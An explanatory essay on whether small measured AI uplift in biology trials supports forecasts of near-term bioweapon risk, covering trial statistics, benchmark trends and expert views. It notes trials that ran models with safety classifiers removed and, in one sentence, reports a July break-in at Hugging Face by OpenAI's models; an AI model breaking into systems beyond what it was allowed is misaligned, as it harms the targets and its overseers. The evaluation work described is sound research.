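# Projecting near-term biological risk from small measured AI uplift

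## The argument from small uplift today to large risk soon

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has remarked on how much the biological knowledge of such models grew as they improved. Knowledge used to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon, so governments, AI developers and biosecurity researchers want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. The wider concern is usually called biorisk, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) defines as the risk that a biological event, such as the release of a biological agent, harms the health of people, animals or the environment.

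In laboratory trials so far, models have given beginners modest help, or none that researchers could detect. But their scores on written biology tests have risen fast and now exceed those of many specialists. Some developers and researchers conclude from these results that today's small help will become dangerous within a few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023, when he warned US senators of a substantial risk within two to three years. Such a conclusion is a projection, which estimates a future value by extending a measured trend, and its reliability depends on each step in the reasoning.

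### What researchers measure

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than similar people do without one. In a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues asked whether people do better with a model than with "internet-only resources". The comparison matters because somebody who finishes a task with a chatbot might have finished it with a search engine. Researchers therefore randomly assign volunteers either to a group that has the model or to a control group that doesn't but usually keeps internet access. A model can answer many biology questions correctly and still produce no uplift, either because the internet was enough or because people could not use the model's answers.

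Most of the public argument is about novices, people with little or no laboratory experience, though each study sets its own definition. Novices far outnumber virologists, so if models could substitute for training, many more people could do dangerous work.

The debate draws on two kinds of measurement, which differ greatly in cost. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or computer tasks on which researchers score a model. One widely used benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In a wet-lab trial, people do physical laboratory work. In one such trial, with 153 novices, the non-profit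 Active Site found no significant uplift.

In a study by Scale AI's research division, novices who took the virology test with help from models scored 28%. That is higher than the experts' average but roughly half of what the latest models score unaided. Some of that shortfall may come from differences between the models in the two comparisons. Even so, a model's own score is a poor guide to how well a person does with its help, and a written test doesn't measure laboratory work.

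### One result, three numbers

Suppose 5 of 100 people complete a laboratory task without an AI model, and 10 of another 100 complete it with one. Researchers have three standard ways to report this result. The difference is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it. The risk ratio is the rate with the model divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no uplift. The odds ratio is the odds of success with the model divided by the odds without it, where odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

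| Measure | Calculation | Result | Implied success with a model for people who succeed 40% of the time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10% − 5% | 5 percentage points | 45% |
| Risk ratio | 10% ÷ 5% | 2 | 80% |
| Odds ratio | (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) | about 2.1 | about 58% |

All three describe the trial correctly, but "five points" sounds small and "twice as likely" sounds large, so a writer can choose between them to reassure or alarm. A more serious problem arises in applying the result to more skilled people. This requires assuming that one of the three numbers stays the same, and the trial doesn't show which one. Depending on the choice, the estimate in the last column ranges from 45% to 80%.

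A constant risk ratio of 2 cannot apply to people who already succeed 60% of the time, because it would give them a 120% success rate. An odds ratio never produces an impossible percentage, which is one reason statisticians like it, but readers often mistake it for a risk ratio. The two are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 75% is a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 3.

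The number of additional successes also matters for estimating harm. If 1,000 people attempt something and a model doubles their success rate, the risk ratio is 2 whatever the starting rate. But an increase from 5% to 10% means fifty more successes, while an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% means one more.

### The five links

The argument from small uplift to large risk has five parts. If any of them is wrong, the argument fails, or at least no longer supports a prediction of when the risk will arrive.

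1. Starting point: trials have measured how much today's models help people with laboratory work.
2. Growth rate: that help, or something that can stand in for it, is increasing at a known speed.
3. Curve: the increase will continue in a known shape up to the date in question.
4. Transfer: an increase on the thing measured will appear as an increase in real laboratory success.
5. Outbreak: more laboratory success will make a serious outbreak materially more likely.

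A projection needs a starting estimate that is reasonably precise and measured on the relevant people and models. Precision is hard to get when few people succeed. In the invented trial above, with 200 volunteers and success twice as common in the model group, a conventional 95% range for the risk ratio still runs from about 0.7 to about 5.6. The data are therefore compatible with the model reducing success by about 30% or increasing it more than fivefold. It is also unclear whom to test. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told Hindustan Times that holders of advanced biology degrees might gain more than novices do. Joe Torres, an author of the Active Site study, said the field lacks good data on whether models add more for laboratory experts or for people who are very good at using AI. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models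 appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish.

Estimating a growth rate takes at least two measurements, made on the same task with similar people and with models from different dates. Wet-lab trials are a poor source of such measurements. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, said in a Financial Times report, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". People who want a rate therefore tend to estimate one from benchmarks, where every new model gets a score. Sella Nevo, who directs the AI security centre at the research organisation RAND, said in Hindustan Times, "We don't know exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance".

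Even an accurate estimate of the recent rate of improvement leaves the shape of the curve uncertain. Suppose novices using the best available model succeeded 10% of the time two years ago and 20% of the time today. A straight line through those points gives 30% in two years and 40% in four. Doubling every two years gives 40% and then 80%, but it must stop before the success rate passes 100%, and two data points can't show when. A forecaster needs more data points or an independent reason to expect one shape over another.

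Applying the rate of improvement on benchmarks to real-world uplift assumes that benchmark gains carry over to laboratory work. One objection is that laboratory work takes practical skill, and a textbook alone cannot teach someone why a delicate experiment failed or what to change next time. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, adds that a person who needs the model's help is badly placed to notice when its advice is wrong, a problem that better manual skill would not solve.

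Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a decent reply to both points in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the transcripts of Active Site's participants and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. If bad advice held novices back, newer models will remove some of that obstacle even if novices' technique doesn't improve. If poor technique was the main obstacle, benchmark scores could rise for years with little effect on what novices can do in the lab. The more accurate advice is evidence for the first possibility, but it isn't a measurement of uplift, because no novice in that comparison worked in a lab with the newer models.

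The outbreak link depends on factors outside the laboratory. Somebody has to want to cause an outbreak, obtain what the work requires, escape detection and manage the release, and success at a trial task is evidence about only some of these requirements. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so skill is evidently not the only constraint. Amodei's answer, in a recent essay that Transformer quotes, is that rented intelligence would give ability to malicious but otherwise average people, who may be numerous.

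The historical record does not clearly favour either view. According to the Greek outlet Enikos's summary of a New York Times analysis, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, has observed that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, and how many the plotters dropped because the work was too hard. If many plots were dropped for that reason, making the work easier would matter a great deal. Direct experiments cannot fill this gap. Steph Guerra, who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the Financial Times that "you can't test biology end to end", since nobody can run a study in which a participant builds a weapon.

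The argument depends on all five of its links. A reader who gives each link an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, is left with about a 33% chance that they all do. If any link fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the danger could still arise in another way, for example through trained biologists or through software that was never used in a novice trial.

### Three claims and the people who make them

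Much of the public disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. A single good trial can support the claim that uplift is small now. The claim that uplift is growing requires a series of comparable measurements. The claim that uplift will pass a dangerous level by a given date requires all five links and a statement of what that level is. A person can hold any of these claims without the others. Uplift might be small and flat, or it might be growing but level off before it becomes dangerous. It might also already be large among people whom no trial has tested.

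Developers' announcements often belong to none of the three. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because, as Hindustan Times reported, they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" means that a company's evidence doesn't exclude the possibility. That may be an excellent reason for caution, but it isn't an estimate of the uplift's size or a date.

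The boldest recent statement about timing comes from Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, which develops benchmarks, including some in virology. He told the Financial Times that he and his colleagues expected "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", referring to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm earlier in 2026. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) relayed that phrase on 3 September. The rest of his remark, in The Irish Times, was more specific and more hedged. He said that the next year could "potentially" bring either a disruption on the scale of the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". He attached no probability to this forecast, and a forecast need not rest on any measured trend. He treated a biological attack within twelve months as a real possibility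 but did not predict one. Treating it as a real possibility still involves assumptions about the outbreak link that no uplift trial can confirm.

Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist who wrote a report on biosecurity, judged chatbots' net effect on present biosecurity risk to be relatively limited, according to Enikos's account of the New York Times analysis. The analysis describes specialised models that learn directly from DNA and cell data as the larger worry. One of these, Evo 2, generated hundreds of thousands of new genomes for a family of viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of them yielded working viruses. If such models are the main danger, a growth rate taken from chatbots and novices may measure the wrong risk. Inglesby, in the same analysis, is more worried about chatbots, because a user can keep asking questions until a problem is solved, which a search engine does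 not allow.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, sees a gap between having instructions and getting a result. He told Hindustan Times that getting a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. His point mainly concerns transfer, and it is a strong reason to doubt any projection that goes straight from test scores to finished work. It is a weaker reason to think the gap will stay the same, since the virology benchmark was written to test troubleshooting, and newer models appear to be better at it.

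Other writers fall between these positions. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which implies that this will happen soon but gives no date. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks, but that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk, but that they and policymakers are unprepared for it.

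Endy and Hausenloy disagree less than the headlines suggest. Endy was describing the present effect of chatbots, and Hausenloy was describing what might happen over the following year, possibly with better models. Both could be right. Their claims would conflict only if Endy also expected the effect to stay limited through 2027, or if Hausenloy thought it was already large.

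## What a small or null uplift result shows

The best starting estimate for novices comes from a single experiment. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had by early 2025 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into finished laboratory work. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Active Site to find out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported that novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Because very few people in either group succeeded, this result is also compatible with models having doubled the novices' chances.

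### The Active Site trial

The team recruited 153 adults in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so the study's "novices" were closer to biology students with little laboratory experience than to random members of the public. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus.

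An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to AI models and 76 to a control group. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. Filters blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. The model group could use any general-purpose model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two released during the trial. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using such models before being assigned to a group.

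Participants had five tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. They then had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The paper calls these three tasks the core sequence, and together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The team gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

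Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who scored the results did not. Two coordinators who did no scoring collected the samples and mixed the groups together before the assessment.

The team also pre-registered the trial, publicly recording its main question and planned analysis before participants started. This stops researchers from trying several outcomes and reporting whichever looks best. The registered primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks. The team added a detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who had been in which group. In that interval, it replaced its planned significance test with one better suited to small counts. It also lowered the target for virus production fivefold, because it had supplied too little material for the original target to be fair. Changes like these can distort a result when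 researchers know which group will benefit, but here they didn't know.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the model group and 12 from the control group. The main analysis includes them and counts them as not having finished, because dropping them would mean comparing only the people who stayed instead of the full, randomly assigned groups.

### Reading nine successes

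Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79, and the difference is 1.4 percentage points in the control group's favour. These counts are too small to show that models made people worse. With one more success in the model group, the two groups would have tied, and with two more the risk ratio would have been about 1.2. Active Site also says in its own summary of the trial that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

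The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about two and a half, or having any effect in between. For the difference in success rates, the interval runs from a decrease of 9.9 percentage points to an increase of 6.9.

The paper also reports a P value of 0.759. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. This does not mean there is a 76% probability that models have no effect.

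The groups were almost the same size, so if models make no difference, each of the nine successes is about equally likely to come from either group. The chance that exactly four come from the model group is about 24%. If models double the success rate, two-thirds of the successes should come from the model group, and the chance of exactly four falls to about 10%. It is about 4% if models triple the rate and under 1% if they multiply it by five.

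Someone who had thought no effect and a doubling equally likely should therefore now put about 71% on no effect and 29% on a doubling. Someone who had been evenly split between no effect and a fivefold increase should now put about 97% on no effect. The nine successes are weak evidence against a doubling but strong evidence against a fivefold increase, so asking whether the trial "showed no uplift" isn't much use without saying how much uplift.

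To claim that an effect is absent, statisticians name the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the interval lies entirely below it. The Active Site result passes this test if the threshold is a fivefold increase, but fails if it is a doubling, because 2 lies inside the interval.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling has a 20% chance of missing a real one.

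Active Site planned for adequate statistical power. Based on pilot work on the separate tasks, the team expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than anyone expected, including the specialists and practised forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. With only about 6% succeeding, a group of 75 yields four or five successes, and random variation in so small a number can hide all but a very large effect.

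Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the 6.6% success rate observed in the control group. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). So if models had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have missed it almost two times in three.

The number of people needed can be estimated with one formula. For a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, where p is the success rate without models and q the rate with them:

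people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for the chosen 5% test and 80% power. For comparing 5% with 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430. For comparing 5% with 25%, the same steps give about 46.

| Success without models | Success with models | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
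|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1.4 | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | about 140 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | about 46 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | about 90 |

The formula is an approximation, and when successes are this rare, an exact test needs somewhat more people. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and needs somewhat fewer people, about 340 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Either way, with 76 or 77 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 20% but will usually miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

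The table also shows that modest help is hard to detect with a hard task. To detect a risk ratio of 1.4, researchers need about 2,200 people per group if 5% of people succeed unaided, but only about 90 if half do. A trial of 4,400 novices in a working laboratory is not feasible. The practical alternative is to look at easier tasks, or at how far people got on the hard ones, and the Active Site team did both.

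### Separate tasks and partial progress

More people in the model group succeeded at four of the five tasks.

| Task | With models | Without models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
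| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

All of these intervals include 1. Cell culture comes closest to a clear result, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was wider, at 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, and the P value fell to 0.025. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts.

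I think the models probably helped with cell culture, but this finding doesn't establish it, for two reasons. First, the team tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests. This is reasonable because each task measures a different skill, but if models had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time. Second, the P value of 0.025 applies only to people who kept attending. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, so the resulting bias is probably small, but the analysis of all participants deserves more weight.

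Partial progress shows a similar pattern. The team had pre-registered an intermediate milestone for each main task, and the model group did better on three of the four: 75% against 65% in cell culture, 29% against 24% in DNA assembly, and 18% against 9% in RNA measurement. For virus production, the rate was 13% in both groups. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself.

After seeing how few people had finished, the team broke the tasks into smaller steps. The model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps, all but the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) The steps are not independent, because anybody who reached the fifth step had already passed the first four, so a small early lead reappears at later steps. The paper's statistical model accounts for this by estimating, for each task, the probability that people with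 models tended to get further. The estimates range from 81% to 96%, which is decent evidence of some help, but much weaker than a lead at 21 of 22 independent steps would be.

The team's other late addition was a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. It started from loose assumptions about plausible effects and updated them with the data. It let skill vary between participants and effects vary between tasks, but pulled the task effects towards their average so that tasks with many successes could inform estimates for tasks with few. The estimated risk ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, including ones the participants never attempted (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that models help at all was about 78% for the core sequence and 86% for the typical task.

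The trial produced two figures for the same sequence, 0.79 and 1.32, because the lower one uses only the nine people who finished everything, while the higher one also uses the many people who finished part of it. A rough calculation by hand comes close to the higher figure. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the virus task, so completing the whole sequence comes down to virus production and DNA assembly. Multiplying the risk ratios for those two tasks, 1.54 and 0.85, gives about 1.3. This treats the tasks as independent, which they are not, since the same able people tend to succeed at both. But it shows that the higher figure comes from the task results and is not an artefact of elaborate statistics.

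The pooled estimates are probably the better guess at the size of the effect, because they use far more of the data. But the primary result is better protected against wishful analysis, because the team committed to it in advance. The paper labels the pooled analyses as post hoc, and choosing an analysis after seeing the results isn't misconduct, but readers can't know what else the team would have tried if the results had looked different. Alternative versions of the pooled model gave broadly similar overall estimates, which partly eases that concern.

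The intervals for the primary result and the typical task both have an upper bound of 2.62. The match is a coincidence and adds no confirmation, because the two intervals come from different calculations about different quantities. Hong and colleagues conclude that their estimate excludes average effects above about 2.6-fold. That conclusion applies to the models, people and period they studied, and it does not rule out a doubling.

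### The earlier studies and the Los Alamos pilot

Two studies from January 2024 had already raised the same problems of interpretation, though neither involved laboratory work. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people at student level answered written questions, half of each group with GPT-4 and half with only the internet. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which participants had the model. The model raised the average score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students.

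OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and described the uplift as mild at most. According to a footnote, the researchers used a stricter threshold because they had compared many outcomes, which is normal practice. If they had tested only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. A reader who sees only "not significant" can't know that the result depended on this choice. OpenAI also pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm when the purpose is to give warning. That is a good reason to look at the size of an estimate and its interval, whatever the significance test shows.

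The experts gained more than the students, but they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered freely, while the students had the public version, which sometimes refused. The study therefore can't show that expertise helps people use a model. It also had only 25 people in each combination of group and tool, so it could detect only very large effects.

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to play attackers and draw up plans, some with a language model and some without. None of the plans was viable. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, an online summary of the study, they all scored between "untenable" and "problematic". When every plan scores near the bottom of the scale, it is hard to tell whether a model helped. Active Site later had the same problem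 with its core sequence. RAND's researchers also acknowledged that results were sensitive to who happened to be on each team.

RAND's abstract says that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, but the release of the report came with the much stronger claim that language models "do not increase the risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that this may overstate the results, since the study had looked only at planning. He made a similar criticism of OpenAI's summary. RAND's study also tested only a few small teams, so it could have missed a real increase in risk and could not have established the stronger claim.

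*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the few public trials of novices in an actual laboratory. It recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone attempted a harmless three-day task with bacteria, and those who failed could try a second time.

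On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the task, against one of the five without it. After two attempts, the count was four against three. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success by a control participant on the second attempt, but its table of results shows two.)

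The risk ratio of 3 on the first attempt, from three successes among the five people with the model and one among the five without, could easily have happened by chance. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, three or more of those four would be in the model group about 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for the difference to pass a one-sided 5% test. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the direction of the result suggestive and the sample too small for clean inference, which seems right.

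Staff at Los Alamos also helped people who got stuck. Most of the control group eventually finished, which left little room for the model to improve the results. For future studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model. The Active Site trial, which started before they published this advice, shows a drawback of following it. A very hard task works well for detecting a model that turns near-certain failure into frequent success. But if the model helps only modestly, almost nobody finishes in either group, and researchers learn little from the final score. Romero-Severson and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they also want researchers to split tasks into segments, record where people go wrong, and worry less about significance tests.

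The Active Site and Los Alamos trials don't contradict each other, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. Both results are easily consistent with a true risk ratio of around 1.4 or with no effect at all. The headline numbers differ mainly because both trials had so few successes.

### Which way the limits push

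Projections from the Active Site result also have to account for how the trial differed from the situation that worries people. Some of these differences made the work easier than it would be for a novice acting alone. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. It separated the workflow into distinct tasks, simplified some of them and used a virus that specialists consider relatively easy to make. Nobody had to carry one product through from start to finish. The 6% success rate therefore probably overstates what similar people would achieve by themselves.

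The effect of these conditions on uplift, which depends on the gap between the groups, is less clear. Supplying materials removed the work of planning and setting up a laboratory. If models are good at that work, the trial missed some of their benefit. If obtaining materials depends mostly on money and access, a model would add little there, and uplift on the whole project could be smaller than uplift on the tasks. The trial can't show which is true, so not every easy condition is a reason to lower the estimate of uplift.

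Other limits suggest more directly that the trial understated what models could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models. Some barely used them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a picture is the obvious way to ask about something that looks wrong. More practised users might have benefited more from the same models. But people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so this null result, too, does not rule out a sizeable effect. Some participants may also have used the models heavily because they were struggling.

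The trial's eight-week length matters too. Participants could work and use their assigned tools only during the sessions, while someone with a serious purpose could take months. At the end, the model group was ahead on most of the intermediate steps. With more time, that lead might have turned into more completed sequences, which would mean the trial was too short to show the full uplift. But the control group might equally have caught up, which would mean the models saved people time without making many more of them capable of the work. Both possibilities fit the faster progress in cell culture, and only a longer trial could show which is right.

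An average effect can also hide a larger effect on the people who matter most to the risk. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation. The team found no sign that models helped these people more or less than others. But comparing the effect of models between subgroups takes far more people than measuring it overall, and the trial had too few people even for the overall measurement. The result provides very little evidence about an unusually capable and determined novice, and none about trained biologists, whom the trial excluded.

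The participants used general chatbots from mid-2025, without specialised biology software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a model can do more when software lets it plan, use other tools and act on the results. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is an estimate for average novices using those chatbots. The benefit was most likely modest, but no benefit and a doubling are both still possible.

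## Which measurements can give a growth rate

The Active Site trial measured how much mid-2025 models helped one group of novices, but a single measurement can't give a growth rate. Estimating one requires either a second, comparable measurement or the growth rate of something else that researchers have measured more often.

### What makes several results a series

Suppose one trial finds that 10% of novices succeed with a 2025 model, and another finds 20% with a 2026 model. The newer model may be twice as useful, but the second team may also have set an easier task, recruited more capable participants or scored more generously. A forecaster can treat the rise as growth in what models contribute only if the trials match on the task, the participants, the control condition, the scoring, and how hard researchers worked to draw out the model's ability.

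The control condition can change even if its rules stay the same. An internet-only group in 2026 searches a web with more AI-written material than in 2024, and search pages now carry AI summaries, which Active Site had to filter out. Suppose the model group's success rate rises from 10% to 20% while a more helpful internet raises the control group's from 5% to 10%. The risk ratio is 2 both times, so uplift measured as a ratio hasn't grown, even though both groups' success rates have doubled. Forecasting the total number of capable people therefore requires tracking the success rates as well as the ratio.

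Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's ability, for example by removing its refusals, giving it search tools, writing better instructions or allowing more attempts. Better elicitation can raise a score just as a better model would. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of government tests on more than 30 systems, gives an example. The institute's staff refined the instructions and tools around a single leading model, and its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A reader who thought the two results came from successive models would mistake better elicitation for rapid progress in the models.

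A single trial can give a growth rate if some participants use an old model and others use a new one, with the same task, control group and graders. This makes the results for the two models mostly comparable, because any oddity of the task or the recruits affects both groups. The design is expensive, though, because each extra model requires its own group of participants.

### The Virology Capabilities Test over time

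Benchmarks offer many more data points, and the series people cite most in this debate comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks dangerous AI abilities, the test's troubleshooting questions often include a picture, and they target knowledge that is important for competent lab work and hard to find by searching the web.

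| Who answered | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties | baseline | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
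| Latest models in a May 2026 press report | May 2026 | 55% to 61% |

The first four figures come from SecureBio. The score for Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench, and those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the Mythos Preview system card, the safety report Anthropic published with that model. The last row comes from Hindustan Times, which put those scores on a par with those of teams of top human virologists.

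Scores have clearly risen, but the rate depends heavily on which rows one compares. From June 2024 to April 2025 they rose by about 17 points, or 20 points a year. Over the next ten months, from o3 to Opus 4.6, they rose by less than 5 points, or about 5 a year. They then rose by 9 points in the two months to Mythos Preview, or about 55 a year. From the first Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the rise averages about 17 points a year, which is the most sensible single figure because it depends least on any one model. But the table mixes developers and does not record the best score in the world at each date, so the slow period may reflect which models are in the table more than the pace of the field.

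The test meets some of the conditions for a valid series. Models answer it alone, so there are no participants or control group to change between runs, but this also means it doesn't measure uplift. A more practical worry is that elicitation can differ between models. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools for its knowledge tests, ran versions with and without harmlessness training, and reported the highest score. Putting such a score in a series with one from a model that lacked those tools would count the tools' effect as model progress. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is therefore the most reliable comparison in the table, because Anthropic ran the test on both and says it had not modified its implementation.

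The size of even that clean step depends on the test. Anthropic also ran both models on two long virology tasks, in which a model works through a complex project on a computer. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. The new model therefore gained 2 and 3 points on these tasks, compared with 9 on the earlier test. Nobody can estimate the growth rate of biological ability from these scores without first deciding which test matters.

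Justen (2025), in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, ran 27 models dating from November 2022 to April 2025 through eight benchmarks under the same conditions, ten times each. On the text-only questions of the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period. This is better evidence of a trend than scores gathered from different developers, and the repeated runs guard against a lucky result. But the text-only questions are a different test from the full set with pictures, so the 2026 scores above can't be used to extend Justen's trend.

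### Saturation, and what happens at the expert average

A benchmark saturates when the best models correctly answer nearly every question, or at least every question with a sound answer key. After that, better models can't score noticeably higher, so the measured growth rate falls towards zero even if the underlying ability is still growing. Most public biology tests have reached this point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, plotted scores on several of them, partly from Justen's data. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts, but they have since passed the experts and approached perfect scores. Epoch AI singled out the virology test as an exception. Scores on it are around 60%, which leaves room for them to rise.

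Developers drop tests once models saturate them. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic left out the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also dropped a set of short computational biology tasks because of concerns about how it had specified and scored them, and a set of "creative biology" questions that it thought its expert testing had superseded. These are reasonable decisions for a company that wants to know about its newest model, but as a result few tests stay in use long enough to give a trend, and those that do are the ones on which models started with low scores.

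A model usually passes the expert average on a written test well before it saturates the test. While it scores below experts, a developer can argue that it lacks knowledge that experts have, and so cannot stand in for one. A higher score removes that argument but doesn't show that the model can stand in for an expert, because the test involves neither a user nor laboratory work. This kind of test can therefore help to rule out danger only while the score is low.

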